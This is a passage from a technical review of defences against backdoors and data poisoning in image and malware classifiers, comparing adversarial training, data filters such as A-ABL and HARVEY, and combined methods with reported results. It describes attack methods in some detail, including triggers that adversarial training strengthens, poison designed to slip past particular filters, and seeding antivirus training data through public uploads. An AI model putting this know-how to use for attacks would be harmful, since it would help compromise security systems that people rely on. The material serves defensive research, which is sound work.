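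A defender rarely knows which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues' composite adversarial training combines two methods, first warping each training image and then perturbing its pixel values. In the 2022 version, with a pixel budget of 2, it cut the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, and none succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, with a worst case of 22.9%. Anti-Backdoor Learning had much higher worst cases on both datasets in the same tests.

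Composite training lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100. Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a poisoned network using some clean data, left an average attack success rate of 7.8% on CIFAR-10 but kept clean accuracy at 88.2%, so a defender with trusted data might well prefer it. Gao and colleagues measured only clean accuracy and attack success, so their results don't establish how well composite training resists evasion. Its pixel budget of 2 is a quarter of the one Mądry and colleagues used, which suggests that composite training resists larger perturbations less well.

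The journal version found more limits. Composite training reduced the success rate of almost every attack to below 10%, but the rate stayed above 10% for an attack whose trigger was a pattern of faint wave-like stripes. Composite training also only partly suppressed the checkerboard backdoor when 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned. Mixing a little random perturbation into the adversarial one recovered one or two percentage points of clean accuracy without weakening the defence much, but mixing in 40% made the defence ineffective in most cases.

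Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for a defender who uses standard adversarial training. It computes small alterations to 1% of the training images so that the adversarially trained network will learn the backdoor. Against adversarial training with a budget of 8, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when the alterations were twice that size. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack reached at most 48.7% against ordinary training, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem is too hard to solve well. A plain checkerboard did far better against standard adversarial training at a budget of 12. Gao and colleagues didn't design an attack against the composite method.

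### Training against simulated poison

Another way to adapt adversarial training is to change the attacker it simulates. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, trained networks against simulated poison instead of altered test inputs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and split it at random into "poisons" and "targets". In the main tests, each image had a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
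2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Run a known poisoning attack for a few steps. It slightly alters the poisons so that training on them would push the network to give the targets the wrong label.
4. Train the network on the altered poisons and the targets together, all with their original labels.

Training thus repeatedly gives the network the correct labels for images that poisoning is meant to make it misclassify. Afterwards, real poison tends to have the opposite of its intended effect. An undefended network assigns the target to the poison's class, whereas the defended one treats the poison as a mislabelled image from the target's class.

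Geiping and colleagues tested this mainly against targeted clean-label attacks. Where possible, the attacker knew the defence and prepared the poison on a network trained the same way. The last column is more realistic because there the defender simulated a single strong attack, gradient matching, regardless of which attack the real attacker used.

| Attack | Part of the network retrained | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
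|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | all, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | all, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | all, from a trained model | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Most of these figures come from about 20 trials, so even zero observed successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

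Geiping and colleagues also compared their method, which trains on simulated poison, with filters and with standard adversarial training. In one test, Bullseye Polytope poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and the defender retrained only the last layer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering stopped the attack completely and kept clean accuracy above 91%. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 8 cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.8%. Training on simulated poison cut the success rate to 10%, with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. The conditions favoured the filters, because this attack clusters its poison around the target and the researchers set the filters up with the exact number of poisoned images.

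The ranking reversed for patch triggers. When a 4×4 patch marked 5% of the training images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a noise pattern and 80% with a Firefox logo. Three filters left the success rate between 69% and 87%. Pasting random pieces of other training images into each image during training cut it to about 26% for both patches and kept clean accuracy around 91%. Searching for the most damaging patch at each step was much less effective, with attack success rates of 63% and 80% for the two patches, and took six hours instead of 17 minutes. Worst-case search helps only if the algorithm can find something close to the worst case, which is apparently difficult for patches.

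In Gao and colleagues' journal version, pasting weakened clean-label patches but gave poor protection against dirty-label ones, so it may not be enough when the labels are false. Training against simulated poison also replaces the usual adversarial examples instead of adding to them, so a system that faces evasion attacks would still need a defence against them.

### Poison that lowers robust accuracy

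Poisoned data can also target the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) altered every image in the CIFAR-10 training set by at most 8 and left the labels correct. They then trained networks adversarially on these images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8.

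| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 82.2% | 50.6% |
| Altered | 8 | 88.1% | 37.6% |
| Altered | 14 | 80.0% | 52.9% |

The alterations make each image easier to classify by strengthening the brittle features of its own class, so a defender who looked only at clean accuracy would think the altered data were better. Suppose a brittle feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and both the poisoner and the evasion attacker can shift it by 2. The poisoner raises the average in the first class to 3. During training, the inner attack lowers it to 1, which still indicates the right class, so the network learns to rely on the feature. In real data the average is only 1, and an evasion attack can lower it to −1, which indicates the wrong class.

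A training budget of 3 would bring the poisoned average down to zero, so the feature would be of no use to the network. More generally, Tao and colleagues prove that doubling the budget is always enough. An altered training image lies within 8 of the original, and an evasion attack moves the original by at most 8, so a budget of 16 covers every image the attacker could produce. In practice, a budget of 14 worked best on CIFAR-10, although it eliminated the gain in clean accuracy.

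The attack requires control of nearly all the training data. Robust accuracy recovered to 47.0% when 40% of the images were clean, and to 50.6% when 80% were clean. Such control is plausible if a company releases a dataset it has deliberately altered, but much less so if an outsider contributes a few files.

In the same tests, removing all the altered images lowered robust accuracy at every proportion tried, because the network lost more from having less data than it gained from having cleaner data. With 10% clean images, training on the clean images alone gave a robust accuracy of 30.7%, compared with 41.5% when the altered ones stayed in. For this attack, raising the budget is a better response than even a perfect filter.

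Other researchers have designed poison to lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes an early attack of this type. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen et al., 2023) reports one that works even when adversarial training allows perturbations at least as large as those used to poison the data. The attack makes the features of different classes overlap, so the images become less useful for any kind of training.

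This doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues' 2021 proof, because the proof's guarantee is weak when the robust loss is high, and confusing images raise that loss.

More recently, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result. Adversarial training on altered data gave a test accuracy of 74.5%, 21.5% lower than training on the original data. However, the comparison appears to be with ordinary training, so part of that drop comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy, rather than from the poison.

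### Attacks that use both routes

An attacker who can reach both the training data and the model's inputs may combine poisoning with evasion. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, describe a backdoor that works only when an input carries both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation. The network resists either one alone, so it looks safe in standard tests for evasion and for backdoors. The combined attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most of their experiments.

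The published defences named in the study examine the finished model or its inputs, or certify its robustness, so the result does not show whether a filter on the training data would have caught the poison. It does mean that researchers testing two defences together need to measure more than robust accuracy on clean inputs and attack success on triggered ones, because neither test includes an input with both an adversarial perturbation and a trigger.

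### Which results conflict

Most of the disagreement about backdoors disappears once the triggers are compared with the budgets. All the tests below used standard adversarial training.

| Test | Trigger | Labels | Poison | Budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj, MNIST | X within the budget | false | 5–30% | 0.3 of 1 | 0–5% |
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | 3×3 sticker | correct | 5% | 0.3 of 1 | 67.2% |
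| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | faint whole-image picture | false | 5% | 4 of 255 | 4.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3×3 checkerboard | correct | 0.5% | 12 of 255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3×3 checkerboard | correct | 0.5% | 16 of 255 | near 0% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3×3 sticker | correct | 5% | 16 of 255 | 100% |

The two MNIST results concern different attacks, so they do not contradict each other. One attack used a faint trigger and false labels, and the other used a strong trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, both groups found that small patch triggers become more effective at moderate perturbation budgets.

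Gao and colleagues' results conflict with Weng and colleagues' at a perturbation budget of 16. Gao and colleagues say that the earlier work ignored the effect of the budget, but Weng and colleagues' supplementary material includes tests at 16, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70.2% on ImageNet. The amount of poison may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used 250 poisoned images and Weng and colleagues used 2,500, and a network that fits its training data poorly at such a large budget may never learn a pattern that appears in only 250 images. The two groups also used different networks, and neither tried the other's settings. Until someone does, a large budget is an unreliable defence against patches. It also reduces clean accuracy, which was about 70% in one test and 62.8% in the other.

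A newer attack, described in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), also casts doubt on the rule that standard adversarial training defeats faint triggers. Its trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with three types of network, adversarial training greatly improved robust accuracy but did not lower the attack's success rate. A computed trigger may be harder to unlearn than an arbitrary picture such as Hello Kitty because it can exploit features that the network already associates with the target class.

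Both groups found that adversarial training strengthens clean-label patch backdoors at some perturbation budgets, which is the most troublesome finding for a system that needs protection from both evasion and poisoning. The affected range includes 8, a common budget against evasion on CIFAR-10. A filter would have to remove the poison before training, and in Weng and colleagues' tests two well-known filters missed much of it.

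## Experiments that combine filtering with adversarial training

At common perturbation budgets, adversarial training tends to stop faint triggers that cover the whole image but not small, strong patches. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore designed their 2024 defence, A-ABL (adversarially robust anti-backdoor learning), to filter out the images with patches first and then train adversarially on the rest. They test the filter alone, adversarial training alone and the two together against the same seven attacks. These are three of the four models needed for a fair comparison.

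### How A-ABL works

Suppose an ordinary network has learned a backdoor, and someone runs an evasion attack on its own training images. Most clean images change class after a tiny alteration. An image with a patch does not, because the network relies so heavily on the patch that faint changes to the pixels can't outweigh it. A-ABL treats this resistance as the sign of poison:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the whole suspect dataset for 20 epochs.
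2. Attack every training image with five gradient steps and a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Discard the images that still get their training label, and keep the ones that the attack changed.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the kept images, using standard adversarial training with a budget of 8 and ten PGD steps.

Step 3 needs a cut-off. A-ABL scores each attacked image with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that exaggerates the gap between right and wrong answers. With that loss's usual settings for CIFAR-10, and *p* as the probability that the network gives to the training label, the score is

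$$s = -0.1\,\ln p + 11.5\,(1-p)$$

An image that resists the attack, with *p* = 0.99, scores about 0.1, while one that the attack has changed, with *p* = 0.01, scores about 11.9. The scores therefore form two groups, and Otsu's method, a standard procedure, picks the cut-off that best separates the groups' averages. The defender does not have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. But Otsu's method, like activation clustering, returns two groups even when the data contain no poison.

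The filter misses faint whole-image triggers. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, alterations within a budget of 2 changed the network's answer on images with these triggers about as easily as on clean ones, so most of the poisoned images stayed in the training set. Adversarial training then deals with them, because a trigger that a small alteration can disrupt is an unreliable cue when the network trains against larger alterations. The filter therefore removes poison that resists small changes, and adversarial training should keep the rest from taking hold in the final network.

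Replacing the attack in step 2 with strong random image changes, of the kind developers use to enlarge datasets, produced much worse filters. With one of these changes, RandAugment, the filter kept only 18% of a dataset poisoned with small patches, and 6.2% of what it kept was poison. With the gradient attack, the filter kept 82%, of which 0.13% was poison.

### Seven attacks on CIFAR-10

Each attack poisoned 10% of the training set, except the clean-label patch, which altered half the images of its target class. The table gives attack success rates and the share of poison in the data that passed the filter.

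| Trigger | Poison left by the filter | Filtering only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Patch computed to excite the network | 0.06% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Patch with correct labels | 0.00% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Different pattern for each image (IAB) | 0.32% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture | 10.0% | 99.95% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
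| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 10.5% | 100% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Slight warping | 11.5% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

On average, the attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time with filtering alone, 59.2% with adversarial training alone and 3.0% with both. Almost no individual attack had a success rate near either of the first two averages, because each defence either nearly eliminated an attack or barely affected it. An attacker who knew that the defender used only one defence could pick a trigger that worked almost every time. The most effective of the seven attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time against both defences together.

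Some of the remaining attack successes are ordinary classification errors. The combined network misclassifies about 17% of clean images, and if those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 1.9% of images end up in the attacker's target class without any backdoor. The success rates of the three patch attacks are below that level.

The paper's tables don't include results for an undefended network, but the same researchers' next paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), does. The later paper uses the same type of network and six of the same attacks, and its results for Anti-Backdoor Learning on those attacks match the earlier ones to the second decimal place, so comparing the two papers is reasonably safe.

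| CIFAR-10, averages | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7% | not reported | nearly 100% |
| Filtering only | 93.6% | not reported | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training only | 83.4% | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Both | 82.9% | 47.2% | 3.0% |

The two missing robust accuracies are probably close to zero. In Weng and colleagues' tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0% under PGD at the same budget.

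### The attack that needed both defences

Six of the seven results could occur even if neither defence makes the other more effective. If a defender could choose the better single defence for each attack, the average attack success rate would be 17.3%, almost all of it from IAB, the input-aware attack. Without IAB, the average would be 3.5% with the better single defence and 2.4% with both.

In IAB, the attacker trains a second network to draw a different trigger for every image. The filter removed roughly 97% of the 5,000 poisoned images. It kept 41,395 of the 50,000 training images, of which about 130 (0.32%) were poisoned. Ordinary training on the filtered set still produced a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time. By comparison, when about 50 small-patch poisoned images remained after filtering, the backdoor worked only 4.5% of the time.

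Adversarial training on the unfiltered data also failed. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time because all 5,000 poisoned images were still in the training set. Filtering left only about 130 of them, and with the same training method the attack's success rate fell to 6.9%.

Zhao and Wressnegger explain this with a separate test in which they varied the poisoning rate. Adversarial training stopped even patch triggers when the rate was low enough, probably because these poisoned images have false labels that contradict their natural features. An adversarially trained network fits its training data less closely than an ordinary one, so it is less likely to learn a special rule for a few contradictory images. The filter thus lowers the poisoning rate enough for adversarial training to work.

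This is the best evidence that the two defences combined can achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, but it comes from one attack on one dataset. On traffic signs, the filter left only about 15 IAB images in the training set, and the attack already succeeded only 0.2% of the time with filtering alone. With both defences, the success rate was slightly higher, at 2.4%.

The explanation may not extend to correctly labelled poison, whose natural features agree with its label. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training strengthens this kind of backdoor even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The clean-label results in the CIFAR-10 table can't resolve the question, because the filter removed virtually all of the poison. On traffic signs, about 30 poisoned images got past the filter, and the attack succeeded 13.0% of the time after ordinary training and 0.8% after adversarial training.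 This result is encouraging but rests on very few images.

### Traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet

The averages on the other two datasets follow the same pattern. Again, the undefended figures come from the 2025 paper.

| Data | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | none | 97.3% | not reported | 99.8% |
| German traffic signs | filtering | 96.1% | not reported | 42.2% |
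| German traffic signs | adversarial training | 89.2% | 61.7% | 55.4% |
| German traffic signs | both | 88.0% | 60.0% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | none | 57.0% | not reported | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | filtering | 57.5% | not reported | 43.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | adversarial training | 41.7% | 20.9% | 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | both | 41.7% | 21.1% | 1.8% |

Choosing the better single defence for each attack would give averages of 4.6% on traffic signs and 2.1% on Tiny ImageNet. On these datasets, most of the benefit therefore comes from covering two kinds of trigger, and the extra effect seen with IAB on CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Covering both kinds is still valuable because a defender can't know which trigger an attacker will use.

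### Which defence produced which gain

Adversarial training provided all of the networks' resistance to evasion. Adding filtering changed average robust accuracy by +0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, −1.7 on traffic signs and +0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, but it removed the backdoors that adversarial training had left in place.

Standard evasion tests, which measure robust accuracy, can't detect those backdoors either. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor worked every time had a robust accuracy of about 46%, slightly higher than the 45.3% of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

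### The price in accuracy and data

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93.7% to 82.9% with both defences, and nearly all of that drop comes from adversarial training. A team that needs protection from evasion has already accepted that loss, and adding the filter lowers accuracy by only another half a percentage point. The ten-point drop is harder to justify for a team worried only about poisoning.

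The filter can also discard much of the clean data. On the unpoisoned traffic-sign dataset, it kept only 49.4% of the images, probably because an ordinary network can classify many signs correctly even when they are slightly altered. Against the warping attack on the same dataset, it removed about 14,300 of 39,209 images (36%), but only about 20 of those were poisoned. Almost all the poisoned images stayed in the training data, and only the adversarial training prevented a backdoor.

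Removing half the unpoisoned signs lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 87.4% and robust accuracy from 62.4% to 61.8%. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute such small losses to the filter keeping images that a faint alteration can push into another class. These images lie near the network's decision boundary and help most in determining its position. Because the filter tends to discard easy images and keep hard ones, it is probably safer for rare cases, such as snow-covered signs, than a filter that removes images far from the class centre. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test rare groups separately.

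The extra computation is less of a concern. If each gradient calculation over the full dataset counts as one unit, 100 epochs of adversarial training with ten PGD steps take about 1,100 units. The filter adds 20 units for the first network and five for the attack. Because adversarial training then runs on fewer images, A-ABL can need less computation overall than adversarial training on the unfiltered set.

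The combined defence became less effective as the poisoning rate rose. At a rate of 1%, none of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 4.4% of the time. At 20%, five of the attacks still succeeded less than 8% of the time, but the warping attack succeeded 14.3% of the time, and under it clean accuracy fell to 72.2% and robust accuracy to 37.2%. The warping attack also adds two correctly labelled decoy images for every poisoned one, so the attacker had altered 60% of the training set.

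### How demanding the tests were

Zhao and Wressnegger measured robust accuracy with the same ten-step PGD attack they used in training. A longer attack usually lowers robust accuracy, so the 47.2% is probably somewhat too high. The comparison between adversarial training with and without the filter should be less affected, since both networks faced the same attack.

The lack of an adaptive attack is more serious. All seven attacks predate A-ABL, and none was designed to exploit its particular weakness. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends both layered defences and tests by attackers who know the defence. A-ABL is layered, but its own paper does not include such a test.

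Such an attacker would look for a trigger that an ordinary network mostly ignores but an adversarially trained one learns. The poisoned images would then have no special resistance in the first network, so the filter would keep them and the final training would strengthen the backdoor. Weng and colleagues' clean-label sticker is such a trigger on ImageNet, where it barely worked until the defender trained adversarially. A-ABL's clean-label test instead used Turner and colleagues' attack, which makes an ordinary network learn the trigger well and so makes the poison easy for this filter to find.

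The tests also did not include inputs with both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation, the combination that Liu, Khalil and colleagues used in 2021 to get past networks that resisted each one separately. The tables do not report the spread across repeated runs. This hardly matters for a difference as large as 59% against 3%, but small differences between attacks may be noise.

The result also holds for three other types of network (VGG16, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121), against which none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 7.7% of the time.

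### Adversarial training after another filter

If adversarial training complements filtering in general, it should also help a filter that wasn't designed for it. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this with D-ST, an older method that sorts training images into clean, suspicious and poisoned groups by measuring how strongly image transformations affect the network's response. On its own, D-ST failed against the warping attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 99.7% of the time, and stopped only about half of the attacks that used the Hello Kitty picture.

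They then trained adversarially on the images that D-ST had not put in the poisoned group. The success rates fell to 3.7% for warping and 6.0% for the picture. This shows that adversarial training can work even after a filter fails, but not that the filter helped, because adversarial training on the unfiltered data had already cut the success rates of the same two attacks to 3.6% and 3.4%. Patch triggers or IAB would have been a better test, since adversarial training alone can't stop them.

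On traffic signs, D-ST did reduce the success rate of the attack using the Hello Kitty picture, from 13.7% with adversarial training alone to 3.6% after D-ST had removed the group it classified as poisoned.

Stricter filtering removed more of the poison but left too little data for effective adversarial training. When the final network trained only on the images that D-ST judged clean, it had just 32% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which had been poisoned with the Hello Kitty picture. Poison made up 0.4% of this subset, compared with 7.8% of the larger one, but clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 45.7%. The attack success rate was also higher, at 11.2%, although about 6% would be expected from the network's mistakes alone.

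### Two filters that failed first

Weng and colleagues had obtained much less favourable results in 2020, when they applied spectral signatures and activation clustering to data poisoned with their clean-label sticker and then trained adversarially on what was left. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the attack's success rate was 99.9% without a filter, 97.1% with spectral signatures and 97.5% with activation clustering.

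They report a "detection rate", defined as the poisoned share of the removed images. This is precision, although their supplementary material describes it as if it were recall, the share of the poisoned images that the filter removed. The distinction matters because all the poisoned images were in a single class of 5,000. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 2,500 of those images carried the sticker, so removing images from that class at random would give a precision of 50%.

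| Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Precision, spectral signatures | Precision, activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| 500 | 10% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 250 | 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Both filters did about as well as random removal. Removing 1,000 images at random from the half-poisoned class would take out about 500 poisoned images and leave the remaining 4,000 still half poisoned. The filters failed even though the researchers told the spectral filter which class was the target and used their knowledge of the true poison to choose which cluster to remove in activation clustering.

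In one ImageNet experiment, activation clustering cut the attack success rate from 65.4% to 11.9%, but its precision was again close to half, and the network's accuracy on clean images of the target class fell from 38% to 8%. Weng and colleagues conclude that the filter had removed so much of the class that the network seldom predicted it for any image, with or without a sticker.

They compared these failures with much better results for the same filters on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, both filters removed only poisoned images at the 5% setting, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.1% to 0.1%. However, the ordinary networks had faced dirty-label poison. The comparison thus changed the labels and the training method at the same time, and either could explain the difference. (Spectral signatures also failed in one of the ordinary tests, leaving a success rate of 98.9% on CIFAR-10.)

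The labels alone might explain the result. Activation clustering relies on clean and poisoned examples reaching the same label through different features. A correctly labelled image of a dog with a sticker still shows a dog, so its activations can look much like those of other dog images. Measuring how much adversarial training adds to this would require running the two missing cases, clean-label poison with ordinary training and dirty-label poison with adversarial training.

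It is also unclear which network supplied the activations. The main paper describes an auxiliary network trained on all the data, as in the original filter. But both the main paper and the supplement later refer to applying the filter to "the two networks", one of them adversarially trained, which suggests that the filter used the adversarially trained network's own activations. If so, the results show that this poison is hard to detect in such a network's activations, but not whether the filters would have done better with an ordinary network's activations.

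These failures don't contradict A-ABL's results, because the filters, the attacks and possibly the networks behind the filters all differed. They do show that a filter placed before adversarial training has to find the particular poison that the training would otherwise strengthen.

### The order of the defences

A-ABL takes its scores from an ordinary network. An adversarially trained one would be poorly suited to the task, because a network trained against a budget of 8 also resists a budget of 2 on many clean images, so resistance would no longer mark an image as suspect. The extra network takes little compute compared with the adversarial training that follows. Manoj and Blum also proved their guarantee for this order, with filtering before adversarial training.

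Adversarial training can come first if the defence that follows it repairs the trained model. Weng and colleagues tested neural cleansing, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a backdoored network. The defender pastes the reconstructed trigger onto images from every class and continues training, so the network learns that the pattern does not predict the class.

Neural cleansing removed the simple sticker backdoor from both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, leaving attack success rates of at most 2.3%. For a more complex watermark, the results differed between the two types of network.

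| Data | Network and labels | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, false labels | 99.7% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarially trained, correct labels | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | ordinary, false labels | 96.3% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | adversarially trained, correct labels | 49.7% | 4.0% |

An adversarially trained network relies more on features that people can see, and the trigger reconstructed from it looked more like the real watermark. This reliance makes the network learn a conspicuous trigger, and it also seems to make the trigger easier to recover. Here too, the labels changed along with the training method. The published results don't include robust accuracy after the repair, so it isn't certain that the extra training preserved the network's resistance to evasion.

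Weng and colleagues suggest this pairing as a quick way to get both kinds of robustness. A cautious developer could filter the data, train adversarially and then repair the model, but none of these experiments tested that sequence.

A defender could also replace the filter with a second kind of adversarial training, as in Gao and colleagues' composite method. Zhao and Wressnegger object that training with two kinds of perturbation takes a lot of computation.

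### Better filters since 2024

Several later defences use evasion attacks to find poisoned data but then train the final network normally. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) count how many small PGD steps it takes to change the network's prediction on each training image. Poisoned images needed more steps than clean ones under all six attacks they tried.

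Those attacks included the blended picture and the warping that A-ABL's filter had missed. Their filter found 97.3% of the blended images and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the clean ones, whereas A-ABL's removed only about a tenth of the blended images. The gap may be due to how the two filters measure resistance. A-ABL checks only whether an image changes class within a budget of 2, while a step count also distinguishes an image that changes class at once from one that takes slightly longer.

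Yin and colleagues also use the attack to relabel suspect images. Once the attack has disabled the trigger in a poisoned image, the network often predicts the image's true label. It did so for at least 40% of the attacked poisoned images, so the defender can relabel suspects without knowing their true labels. Relabelling in this way cut the backdoor's average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 0.3%, with a clean accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 87.0% for the undefended network. Random labels left a success rate of 1.3%. The method worked less well when only 1% of the data was poisoned, because the network then learned the backdoor less strongly.

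*How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset without Auxiliary Data?* (2024) also uses adversarial perturbations against backdoors and reports an average success rate of almost zero across eight attacks.

HARVEY, a 2025 method from the same group as A-ABL, returns to filtering followed by ordinary training. To find the poison, it trains a network to be as backdoored as possible. It starts with the half of the data that an ordinary network learns most easily, since most of the poison is there. A new network learns from those images and unlearns the others, then helps to choose a set with a higher proportion of poison for the next round. After 20 rounds, the network has learned the backdoor and little else, so the images it still fits well are probably poison. HARVEY uses an earlier version of the network, which still recognises ordinary objects, to recover clean images that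 were flagged by mistake.

On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY found 99.7% of the poisoned images on average, although about a third of the images it removed were clean. The average attack success rate was about 0.8%, and no attack's rate exceeded 2%. IAB, the attack that A-ABL's filter couldn't stop on its own, also had a success rate of 0.8%. Clean accuracy was about 93.5%, almost the same as without a defence.

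HARVEY therefore suppresses these backdoors at least as well as A-ABL, without the ten-point loss of clean accuracy. A-ABL uses adversarial training partly to make up for a rough filter, so a filter that removes virtually all the poison eliminates one reason for combining the defences. Adversarial training would still be necessary against evasion, which HARVEY doesn't address and its evaluation doesn't measure.

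In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, the same researchers, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), choose clean images differently. They keep only a subset of images about which the network stays uncertain during training. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is about 0.69 when a network splits its prediction evenly between two classes and about 0.06 when it gives one of them 99%. Each image's score is its entropy, rescaled within each epoch and then averaged over many epochs. A trigger makes the network confident early, so poisoned images score low.

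This method tries to keep only enough informative clean images to train an accurate network. It reportedly stopped all the backdoors investigated, with little loss of clean accuracy. However, the subset may be too small for adversarial training, which did badly on D-ST's smallest subset.

The obvious next experiment is to apply one of these newer filters before adversarial training and measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success together. It should include weak clean-label stickers, which A-ABL's tests did not include and which adversarial training is most likely to strengthen.

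## Tests on malware, network intrusion and other high-stakes data

The evidence for A-ABL comes from small images of animals, vehicles and road signs. Computer security is a harder setting because criminals attack the classifiers and can often get files into the training data. The experiments below test whether classifiers can tell malware from harmless programs and find attacks in records of network traffic.

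### How security data differ from images

An attacker who alters a photograph can change every pixel, but has to keep the changes small or people will notice. Changes to malware can be large because nobody looks at the file, but the program must still run and do its damage, which rules out most random changes. In *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017) found a real malicious Android app that a classifier had missed. The app requested seven permissions that it never used, and when they deleted those requests, the classifier recognised it as malware.

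Many Android detectors describe an app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it may send text messages. The perturbation budget is then the number of features an attacker may flip. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked several detectors of this kind. Their attack succeeded against an ordinary network more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten flips. Two adversarially trained detectors resisted better at that size, but with no limit on flips the attack beat them 99.5% and 96.6% of the time. A small budget makes sense for images because large changes are visible, but a malware author doesn't have that reason to stop at ten flips.

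Weaker attacks had made some detectors look safer than they were. One hybrid defence had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 attacks that could make unlimited changes, yet the new attack succeeded against it 94.6% of the time. Attacks designed for images produce fractional changes, which can be lost in rounding, as when a change of 0.4 is rounded down to "no". Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered lists of features rather than the apps themselves, so some of their changes may be hard to make in a working app. Among the defences compared in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), only adversarial training gave significant robustness, and it worked best against the attacks used in training.

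Tafreshian and Zhang (2024), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks*, let a simulated attacker change features of network traffic such as the length of a connection and the number of bytes sent. Whenever the bytes sent went up, they also adjusted the permitted range for bytes received. Limiting each feature separately would have allowed many records that no real connection could produce.

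Security data also go out of date because both harmless software and malware keep changing. Antivirus companies therefore retrain on newly collected files, and each round gives attackers another chance to add poison, as Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAMP*. Some of those files come from public services such as VirusTotal, which scans anyone's uploads with dozens of antivirus programs. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, consider uploading files to these services a practical way to add poison, but their attack needed poison to make up 7.5% of the training set on average. They estimate that guaranteed success would take a few million uploaded files.

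Antivirus companies check labels strictly, so attackers tend to use clean-label poison, which consists of harmless programs carrying a trigger that the attacker later adds to malware. Xin and colleagues strengthen such attacks by first making the harmless programs look more like malware, which is similar to what Turner and colleagues did with images. Xin and colleagues report that representative defences gave limited protection.

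### Filters for security data

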